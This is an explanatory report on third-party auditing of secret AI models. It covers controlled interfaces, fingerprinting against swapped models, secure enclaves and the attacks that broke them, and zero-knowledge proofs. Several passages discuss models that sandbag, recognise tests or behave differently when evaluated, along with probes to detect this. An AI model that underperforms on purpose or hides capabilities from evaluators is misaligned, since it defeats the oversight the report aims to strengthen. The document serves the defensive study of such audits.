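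Outsiders can also treat a refusal to provide evidence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable, which is called drawing an adverse inference. Courts sometimes do this when a party withholds a document it controls. An auditor could write the same rule into its agreement. For example, it could state that it will report the chemical-weapons claim as unsupported if the developer refuses to provide a version of the model without safeguards.

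A refusal to grant access is stronger evidence of a dangerous model when fewer developers with safe models refuse. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a dangerous model, and 18 of those 20 refuse. If 24 of the 80 developers with safe models also refuse because they fear leaks, then 18 of the 42 refusals, or 43%, come from developers with dangerous models. If access terms that reduce the risk of leaks persuade all but four of the 80 to accept, the share rises to 18 of 22, or 82%. In practice, outsiders can treat silence as bad news only if they know who refused, so they can't draw this inference when developers withdraw quietly.

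Anthropic's November redactions are only a weak sign that the hidden material was unfavorable, because even a company with reassuring evidence would want to hide its research methods from rivals. The cancelled check on computing power is harder to justify on those grounds, since METR could perhaps have reported a rough split without describing any training method. Still, competitors might have learned something about Anthropic's plans from a rough split, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the result would have embarrassed it.

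Professional sanctions would put pressure on auditors as well as developers. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation for poor work, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. An auditor that leaked one developer's secrets, or carelessly approved a model to please a client, could then lose all its clients at once. But to judge whether an auditor had been careless, the nonprofit's inspectors would need to read the evidence that the developer had redacted, so developers would have to trust another group of people with their secrets.

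## Can a controlled interface replace a copy of the model?

A controlled interface can replace a copy of the model for most of the tests an auditor wants to run. The auditor sends questions or programs to the developer's computers and gets results back without receiving the weights. But the developer operates the interface, so the developer can read the questions, and the auditor can't be certain which model answered them. Researchers have found ways to detect a swapped model, but these work best when the auditor has something trustworthy to compare the model with.

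### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. He pointed out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Laboratories that print DNA to order already do something similar. Their customers receive DNA without owning the printer, and the laboratories can screen each order for dangerous sequences.

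Publishing only part of a model gives a developer much cruder control than an interface does. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the final piece of code it needed to generate text. The release was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. A developer that keeps the model behind an interface can limit how many requests each person makes, watch for misuse, and withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous.

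Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse by customers, but he also suggested a way for outsiders to study a secret model. A researcher could upload a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and send back the results.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) used published research and twelve interviews to work out what outside researchers would need. They recommended a "research API", an interface that would give trusted outsiders access to token probabilities, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes and more information about training. It would also keep old versions available. Auditors need old versions too, because nobody can repeat a test on a model that the developer has withdrawn.

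They left out permission to read or change a model's internals, partly because the methods that use it were immature. They also warned that someone with full access to a model's internal signals could work out its approximate weights. Suppose one step in the invented model multiplies the 16,000 numbers that represent a token by a table of weights to produce 16,000 new numbers. The table holds 16,000 × 16,000 weights, or 256 million. An observer who sees both sets of numbers gets 16,000 equations from each token, so 16,000 suitable tokens are enough to solve for all the weights. The auditor's 500 answers contain 500,000 tokens. Other steps are harder to reconstruct, but this risk is another reason for the developer to keep the raw signals on its own computers.

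### What an interface can offer beyond chat

Charnock and colleagues list many operations that a developer could permit. The main ones would have these uses in the audit of the chemical-weapons claim:

| Operation | What the auditor could find out | What leaves the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off safeguards | Whether refusals were hiding knowledge | Answers, which may contain dangerous chemistry |
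| Reading raw reasoning | Whether the model worked out an answer and then withheld it | Longer text, which would help an imitator more |
| Seeing token probabilities | Whether the right chemical was a close second choice | Numbers that can reveal the model's width |
| Testing versions saved during training | When the model gained or lost the knowledge | Answers, and some hints about training |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training brings out hidden knowledge | Answers from the altered model |
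| Reading internal signals | Whether a probe finds signs of deliberate failure | One score per answer, or the raw signals |
| Changing internal signals | Whether the model behaves differently when it seems less aware of a test | Answers from the altered model |
| Running the auditor's own code | Anything that combines these operations | Whatever the code returns |

Changing internal signals can take very little code. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher changes three of the numbers inside a small Llama model as it completes the phrase "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for example from "truth" to "lie".

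### One request from start to finish

The example comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers experiment on large models running on shared computers. NDIF hosts only models with public weights, so the steps below add some controls that the developer of a secret model would need. Suppose the auditor wants to run a probe for sandbagging on the model's answers.

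1. The auditor writes a short program on an ordinary laptop, using a software package called NNsight. The program asks a question, reads the signals at layer 60, applies the probe and saves the score. NNsight turns these operations into a list that shows how each one feeds into the next, and sends the list to the server.
2. The server checks who sent it. NDIF users need a personal key, and the model's provider must have authorised them to use that model. A developer with a secret model would also check the list itself. It could allow the auditor to read layer 60 and refuse a request to copy the weights.
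3. The developer applies a rate limit, which caps the number of requests in an hour or a day. Shevlane proposed such limits to stop users from collecting enough answers to train an imitation.
4. The server passes the list to the machines that hold the model. A very large model runs on several machines at once, and each of them receives the whole list. They carry out the auditor's operations in between the model's own. Any change affects only this request, so other users still get the original model.
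5. The machines return only the values that the auditor's program marked for saving. The developer can apply an egress limit here, such as one 16-bit score per answer.
6. The developer records who sent the request, which operations ran and what left. The auditor should keep its own record too, because the developer could alter the original.

This arrangement protects the weights better than it protects know-how. To write the program, the auditor has to know roughly how many layers the model has and what each part does. Researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager disagreed about how far a developer could avoid revealing such details. One thought outsiders could map what happens inside a model without seeing the actual numbers. Another thought any such system would reveal the number and size of the model's parts.

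The technology is not the main obstacle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it feasible for companies to offer their system, NDIF, for closed models. They also describe Garçon, an older tool that Anthropic built so its own researchers could inspect large models remotely. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher sends, which makes it unsafe for several people to share one copy of a model. NDIF instead accepts a list of defined operations, which lets people share a model safely and would also make an auditor's request easier for a developer to check.

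Reading internal signals can also be fast. AISI's *vLLM-Lens* is a free add-on for vLLM, a popular program for running language models. When a request arrives, the add-on picks up the researcher's instructions, reads or changes the signals for that request alone while the model runs, and returns any saved signals with the answer. In one test, AISI applied three lie-detection probes to 371 examples on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, in less than four and a half minutes on 16 chips. On a smaller model, collecting signals made the program about 20% slower. The add-on handles only the residual stream so far, which is the running total that each layer of a model updates and passes on, so some experiments would need extra code.

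### When a person approves the code

A developer may prefer to have its staff read the auditor's code before running it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the French video site Dailymotion did this in 2023 with software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the site's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion gave them made-up data to practise on, read the code they wrote, and ran it on the real data. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote such videos, and they never saw the real data.

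Manual approval lets the developer catch problems that an automatic check might miss, such as a program that hides stolen data in its results, but it also shows the developer exactly how the test works. A developer that reads the auditor's code for detecting sandbagging could train a model to beat it. OpenMined is working on ways to keep the code private as well. In its projects so far, the system's owner could reject any question, so the researchers could study only what the owner agreed to.

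Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on who gets access, and that a central organisation could host models from many developers. Either would help an auditor whose requests a developer kept refusing, although a central host would attract thieves because it would hold several companies' model weights.

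### What developers granted in 2025 and 2026

Most outside evaluators have received access from the upper rows of the table, often briefly. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had one week. In one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own unpublished results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing about the model, but METR had to trust that it was true.

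Access to models' raw reasoning has improved. All four companies in METR's early-2026 risk report allowed it, and OpenAI's joint project with Apollo Research even included editing the reasoning. OpenAI has also supplied model versions with reduced safeguards for hacking tests.

Developers have been slower to let outsiders work with internal signals. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what a developer's employees can do with a model and what outsiders can. For example, Anthropic's staff could suppress the signals associated with recognising tests, while Apollo Research was still asking in May 2026 for outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

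Apollo proposes that developers offer a ready-made setting that makes the model less aware of being tested. An evaluator could use it without seeing any internal signals, so it would reveal little confidential information. The evaluator would have to trust that the setting worked as the developer described, though comparing the model's behaviour with it on and off would provide some evidence.

### Did the right model answer?

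A company that sells access to a model can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. A developer facing an audit might instead be tempted to connect the auditor to a model that had never learned about chemical weapons, and later sell one that had.

Auditors can look for a swap by fingerprinting, which means identifying a model by its distinguishing characteristics. *AdaptPrint* (2026) separates white-box fingerprints, taken from weights or internal signals, from black-box fingerprints, taken from answers alone. The crudest black-box method is to ask the model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues secretly instructed three models to call themselves LLaMA, which made asking much less reliable. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of a compressed copy of it, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Earlier researchers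 had used the same method to tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

Auditors can do much better if they have a trusted copy of the model to compare with. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. For each token, let *s* be its surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gives it. Let *H* be the average surprise the copy would expect at that point, and σ² the variance. The score for an answer is

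*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

where the sums run over all its tokens. Honest hosts run the same model with different settings, and this shifts all the scores together. The test therefore first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores average about zero. Then it counts the answers that still score above 3, since another model tends to write a few answers that stay surprising at any temperature.

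With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. When another model answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it never detected the swap in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. A dishonest developer would probably choose a substitute closely related to the real model, so this failure is more relevant to audits than the average result. An auditor of a secret model also lacks a trusted copy to compare with, which is why it needs the interface.

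Other methods don't require a copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports fingerprinting 165 models by asking each for a single token many times and recording how often each reply appeared. The equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. If 2 of 100 developers swapped models after an audit, the test would probably catch both, but it would also wrongly flag about seven of the 98 honest developers.

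Methods that compare a model's answers with its earlier ones can be far more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that the probabilities for one token of output can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) need only the output tokens, not their probabilities. They look for prompts for which two replies are equally likely and more likely than any other. At a very low temperature, the model gives each of the two about half the time. If even slight retraining makes one more likely, the model gives that reply almost every time. Their method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier methods.

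To check that the public gets the model it tested, an auditor could use either method to record one fingerprint during the audit and another from the released product. It should take the second through ordinary customer accounts. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. If the fingerprint changed, the developer would need to explain why before anyone called it fraud, because new software or a repaired safeguard can also change a model's answers.

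Matching fingerprints show that two interfaces connect to the same model, but they don't show that the developer described that model truthfully. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software check works reliably against a determined provider, and they suggest secure enclaves, which can prove what software is running.

### The interface in the invented case

Suppose the auditor asks each of its 500 questions ten times with safeguards and ten times without. At a rate limit of 500 requests a day, the 10,000 requests would take 20 days, which is about all the time many evaluators could hope to get. At 5,000 a day, they would take two days and leave time for fine-tuning. The auditor should therefore negotiate the rate limit before it agrees to a deadline.

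The answers would contain about 170 million bits, so the developer would have to set the egress limit well above the 10 million bits needed for a single round of questions. Even with a limit of 200 million bits per audit, a thief would need 40,000 audits to copy the weights.

| | Chat with safeguards removed | Interface that also fine-tunes and runs the auditor's code |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor learns | How the model answers the 500 questions | Also whether training brings out hidden knowledge, and what probes find |
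| What leaks | The answers reach the auditor, and the questions reach the developer | Also some of the model's architecture, and the auditor's methods |
| Whom each side must trust | The auditor trusts the developer to connect the right model and not train on the questions; the developer trusts the auditor with the answers | The same, and the developer also trusts its own checks on what the code returns |
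| What stays untestable | Whether the model held back, and whether it was the right one | Whether it was the right one |

Fingerprinting is of limited help with the last row, because the auditor's most important results come from a version the public never gets. A model without safeguards should have a different fingerprint from the product, even if the developer is honest. The auditor could give both versions a few hundred harmless chemistry questions, and a large difference in their scores would suggest that they were not the same underlying model. But if the developer had removed only the knowledge of chemical weapons from the version it gave the auditor, both would do equally well.

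## Can a model be tested inside hardware that neither side can read?

An auditor can test a model inside hardware that neither side can read, but both sides still have to trust the companies that make and run the hardware. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. A developer can load its weights there and an auditor can load its questions, and neither sees what the other loaded. Google DeepMind and several partners tested a commercial model this way in 2026, but Google supplied the model, the computers and part of the proof that the computers were running the right software. Researchers also keep finding ways for an attacker who controls the machine to break its enclave.

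### How an enclave works

On an ordinary cloud computer, encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but the processor has to decrypt the file to compute with it. The cloud company can then read the contents from memory, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The company could also run a different program from the one its customer requested and send back false results. Enclaves are meant to prevent the company from doing either.

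The protection relies on secret numbers that the chipmaker, such as Intel or AMD, burns into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private key from them, and the chipmaker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the processor creates a second, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It decrypts data as it reads it and encrypts results before writing them back, so someone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops.

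Large AI models do most of their computing on AI chips separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover those chips too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can run its own enclave, connected by an encrypted link to the one on the main processor. The chip also switches off its debugging features during the computation, because they could expose the data.

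The two sides also need to know what the enclave is running. They find out through attestation, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. In the invented audit, the auditor would then do the following:

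1. It sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a signed report that contains this number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
2. It checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates.
3. It compares the hashes in the report with those of the software it expects.
4. It encrypts its 500 questions so that only this enclave can read them, using a public key that the enclave created at startup and included in the report.

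The developer makes the same checks before it sends the weights. If any hash is wrong, neither side sends anything.

A correct hash shows which program the enclave is running, but not what the program does. For that, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it, and get an identical file. Software that allows this has a reproducible build. The auditor doesn't need to do the work itself. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person can expose a substitute by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

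Only the chipmaker can rebuild the lowest layer, the processor's internal software, because its source code is secret. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable, since users already rely on the chipmaker for the signatures. The same layer runs on every customer's machine, so a cloud company can't alter it to attack one victim.

### Protecting two users from each other

Enclaves were designed to protect one user from the machine's operator, but an audit has two users who also need protection from each other. Attestation would correctly identify a program even if that program copied the auditor's questions and sent them to the developer. Both sides therefore need to agree on what the program does before they trust it with anything.

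This is easy when the program is short and public. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a program that takes two numbers, reports only which is larger, and deletes both. Each millionaire checks that the enclave is running this program and then sends in their balance.

An audit is harder because the code may be secret too. The code that runs the model describes its architecture, which is part of the developer's know-how. The auditor's code might show how the auditor detects sandbagging. If each side hides its code, neither can rule out that the other's code steals something.

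Trask and colleagues get around this by letting each side hide how its code works while limiting what the code can do. Code that runs a model consists largely of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and many of these come from public software libraries. Only the way the developer combines them is secret. The two sides agree on an allow-list of operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The developer redacts the secret parts of its code, and a program in the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations on the list. The auditor can redact its own code in the same way. Both sides must approve all code before it runs.

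An allow-list can't fully protect the weights, because the auditor's results have to leave the enclave. Hidden code could use ordinary arithmetic to copy part of the weights into those results, so the developer also needs a limit on how much data can leave.

Approving code in advance suits a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended investigation, because an auditor who thinks of a better test after reading the first answers has to submit new code and wait for approval. *INTCC* (2026) proposes letting the auditor write and change instructions outside the protected area while the sensitive data stays inside a fixed, attested program. That program would track which results derived from secrets and release those results only through functions that both sides had approved.

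### A first trial with nothing at stake

OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI tried joint approval in 2024, using public stand-ins for a secret model and secret test questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

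The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Sending the model and questions to the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing, reading and approving code. The participants found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection.

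The trial hid the data but not the code. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could see the code that AISI used to put the questions to the model. The researcher running the test could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real audit.

### The double-blind tests of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls them double-blind because the evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model with secret weights.

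AVERI tested it first, using questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

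The AILuminate test ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the approvals. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps for such a test:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers its questions and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
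3. Each side asks for a signed report of the enclave's software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and questions to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, with any sensitive parts redacted.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

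AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. Trask and colleagues report no scores for Gemini, so their paper is evidence that the method can run but doesn't show whether the model is safe.

A developer that can't see the questions or the answers can't tell whether a bad grade was fair. By contrast, when METR reviews a company's risk report, the company can read a draft and point out mistakes. In a hidden test, the auditor and developer could agree in advance to show a few disputed answers to a neutral expert, although this would give one more person access to the questions.

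### How much Google had to be trusted

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the 2026 tests. The first is that some of Gemini's code is Google's own rather than from public libraries, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code, and that the allow-list, which was meant to let each side hide its code safely, would cover only part of it.

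They also couldn't offer fully reproducible builds. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the hashes that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But outsiders can't rebuild the exact files, because the process uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports.

These weaknesses are more serious together than separately. An enclave's user is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chipmaker conspire. In these tests, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI was trying to hide its questions. Anyone who suspected Google of wanting the questions would have to trust its code, builds and verification service.

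This was still clearly better than sending the questions through an ordinary interface, where even an honest company might train on them by accident. Taking them from the enclave would probably have required deliberate tampering, which would be much harder to excuse if discovered. Running the test in another company's cloud would reduce Google's role, but Google would then have to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's data centre.

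### Reading a model's internals without copying them

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has worked on letting auditors examine a model's internals inside an enclave, and helped produce Tlaie and Farrell's 2025 paper on the security of such tests. A later paper, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, proposes keeping the model in an enclave and giving the auditor a standard interface for measuring internal signals without seeing the weights. It also proposes an egress pipeline, a set of controls on everything that leaves the enclave, to limit how much an auditor could extract.

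According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), the permitted operations would include recording internal signals, steering the model, and measuring how strongly each part of the input affects the output. If the model sends each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, the auditor could also see which experts handled each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used for its tests.

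With Pour Demain's design, the raw signals would stay in the enclave and the auditor would run its probes there. If the auditor in the invented case tried 200 probes and each returned a 16-bit score for all 500 answers, 1.6 million bits would leave the enclave, well within a limit of 10 million bits. The auditor could also test new ideas on the stored signals, as long as the enclave was still running.

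An egress limit still can't protect short facts, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. The developer therefore has to check what the results reveal as well as how large they are. It could, for example, release only averages over 50 or more answers, but an average might hide the one answer that should worry the auditor.

### The cost in speed

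Enclaves slow ordinary use of a model very little. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% but don't report a measurement of their own. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the effect on Nvidia's newer B200 chips by running the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off. When they configured the system correctly, it processed only a few percent less text with the protection on.

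Reading a model's internals increases the enclave's overhead, the extra time it adds. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips and read its internal signals with AISI's vLLM-Lens. The enclave's overhead was 33.4% while the signals were being read, compared with 6.7% when the model ran normally. They give an overall range of 33% to 38%, but the 38.3% figure seems to come from a second model, which they don't name.

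The extra delay comes from the link between the main processor and the AI chip. Writing one token takes hundreds of small operations. Normally, the AI chip records the sequence once and replays it each time the main processor sends a single instruction. vLLM-Lens must copy out signals between operations, which a replay doesn't allow, so the main processor has to send each operation separately. Inside an enclave, the two chips must also encrypt what they send each other, so sending hundreds of instructions takes much longer than sending one.

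Times for what appears to be the second model show how much of the delay comes from each source:

| How the model ran | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, with replay | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| With replay switched off | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| With vLLM-Lens reading signals | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

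Reading the model's internals causes most of the delay. It made the work 3.5 times slower without an enclave and 4.9 times slower with one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off replay only for the layers that the auditor wants to read, which might remove much of the delay. Tinfoil sells enclave hosting and so has an interest in these results, but even a 4.9-fold slowdown is acceptable for an audit. A set of tests that would take ten days without an enclave would take about two weeks with one.

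Pour Demain's measurements show that the method is fast enough, but not that it is secure. The model tested was GLM-5.1, whose weights anyone can download, so no developer was risking a secret. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes enclave technology as ready for use but says somebody still has to build and test the interface for examining internals.

Larger models may leak information in new ways. The invented model's trillion weights would fill at least 13 chips like the one used for Gemini, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that when many chips work together, the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model's design.

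### How researchers have broken enclaves

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that someone who controls the machine can defeat an enclave. In TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, the attacker must control the operating system and place a small device between a memory module and its slot. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, and reports that it takes about three minutes. It works against the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that it also defeats Nvidia's attestation, which depends on those enclaves.

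Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist attackers with physical access to the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD doesn't plan to release a fix. The researchers suggested software countermeasures, but these would probably be expensive. Nobody has found evidence that criminals or governments have used the attack.

Other attacks don't require anyone to touch the machine. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's enclaves. Tom's Hardware reports that it let a malicious cloud company read and change an enclave's memory using software alone, and that it worked every time. The company could also forge attestation reports, so users might not notice anything wrong.

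Another group, from Google and the University of California San Diego, found that a cloud company could infer secrets in an Intel enclave by watching how the enclave used shared parts of the processor. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance when they write the software that runs inside the enclave.

ANSSI concludes that enclaves aren't secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises anyone worried about such an attack to use a cloud company they trust, or their own machines in a guarded building. When it wrote, customers also couldn't verify every step of startup on the main type of enclave that cloud companies offered. ANSSI still recommends enclaves as an extra layer of protection because they make many attacks harder.

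Chipmakers do fix some flaws, and an auditor can refuse to use a machine whose attestation report shows outdated internal software. But physical attacks have no comparable fix, so the location of the machine determines who could carry one out:

| Who keeps the machine | Who could attack it | What a successful attack could give them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer's staff | The auditor's questions, or a forged report of a test that never happened |
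| The auditor | The auditor's staff, or a thief who breaks in | The developer's weights |
| A cloud company | The cloud company's staff | The weights and the questions |

For the invented audit, the developer's own data centre is probably the best place for the hardware. Stolen weights would be a much greater loss than 500 stolen questions, and a developer is unlikely to hand over its weights if it doubts the hardware. The auditor would then need protection against the developer, such as a locked cabinet with its own seal and camera.

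Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) observe in *Attestable Audits* that using several kinds of enclave would make a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose the auditor runs the same test on three brands of hardware, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each. To forge matching results, the attacker would have to break all three, which has a 0.1% chance. But breaking any one would expose the weights and questions, and the chance of that is about 27%.

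### Connecting the tested model to the one on sale

Attestation proves, at most, that a file with a certain hash got a certain score. It can't show that the developer sells the same model to the public. Beers and Toner leave this problem to future versions of OpenMined's system, but Schnabl and colleagues have built a prototype that addresses it.

In their design, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. Customers who later use the model also connect to an enclave, which hashes the model it has loaded, compares the hash with the one in the published record, and does not run if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

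The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves couldn't use AI chips. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, at 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip without an enclave. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expected AI chips with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to perhaps fivefold, and the later measurements on Nvidia's chips suggest it could be far smaller.

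The greater difficulty is that a developer would have to serve every customer from an enclave. It would also need a new audit after every update, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Auditors can instead use ordinary customer accounts to compare fingerprints of the tested and released models, which gives weaker evidence but doesn't require the developer to change anything.

The same technique could help prevent the developer from secretly removing the dangerous knowledge from the version without safeguards, which a controlled interface doesn't prevent. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave compress a model and certify that the smaller version came from the larger one, and they suggest the same step could handle fine-tuning. The developer could therefore load the weights of the model it sells, and the enclave could fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, using a method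 both sides had approved. The auditor would then know that the test version came from the real product.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. That would give auditors evidence about earlier versions of a model as well as the finished one.

Attestation can't make up for poor evidence. If the developer loads its training record into an enclave, a hash can show that nobody changed the file afterwards, but not that the record is complete. A model that can detect tests may also detect them inside an enclave.

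A published hash of the auditor's 500 questions would prove that two developers had faced the same test, but the public couldn't tell from it whether the questions were good or far too easy. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor first agrees on the questions and test code with a regulator, so the public would have to trust that regulator's judgement even if the hardware worked perfectly.

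## Can cryptographic proofs or an AI intermediary replace human inspection?

Cryptographic proofs and AI intermediaries can do parts of an inspection, but people still have to choose the questions and check that the developer's records are complete. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular secret model produced a particular answer, without requiring anyone to trust a chipmaker. An AI intermediary can read a developer's whole training record and answer an agreed question about it, and its operator then deletes the AI. However, a proof can't show that the test was any good, and the AI can read only what the developer gives it.

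### Fixing a secret in advance

A hash commitment lets someone fix a secret now and reveal it later, so that others can check it hasn't changed. Suppose the auditor in the invented case decides that the developer's claim fails if more than five of the 500 answers give serious help. The auditor wants to hide this limit until the test is over, and the developer wants to be sure the auditor won't change it afterwards. The auditor therefore publishes a hash of the limit combined with a long random number. After the test, the auditor reveals both, and the developer hashes them again to check that the result matches the published one. Without the random number, the developer could hash all 501 possible limits and see which one matched.

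The developer can commit to its weights in the same way before it sees any questions, so that it can't retrain the model to suit them. But it would have to hand over all the weights to open an ordinary hash commitment.

### Proving a fact without revealing the secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the colours differ, without telling him which is which. Ben hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would get 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben can therefore be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't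 know which ball is red.

Proofs about AI models also rely on random challenges that a cheat would almost certainly fail:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. It runs the model on a question and writes out the computation as a very long list of numbers linked by equations.
3. It encodes the list so that one false step spoils a large share of the encoded numbers. It also mixes in random numbers to hide the secret ones, and commits to the result.
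4. A hash of that commitment determines which places in the list the developer must open. The developer can't predict them, so it can't prepare only those places.
5. The auditor checks the opened places against the equations and the commitment to the weights.

Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind, which needs no conversation between the two sides, a zkSNARK.

### From small models to a large one

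In 2024, researchers first demonstrated the whole process for test scores. A developer could publish a score with a proof that certain committed weights had produced it, and users could later challenge the developer to show that an answer came from the same weights. Such proofs took so much computation that they were limited to fairly small models. One system from that year, zkLLM, took around 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. In April 2026, Bicakci still judged proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of weights (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*).

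In November, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that handles much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures for one Nvidia H100 chip:

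| Step | Time or size |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second |
| One proof, for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds |

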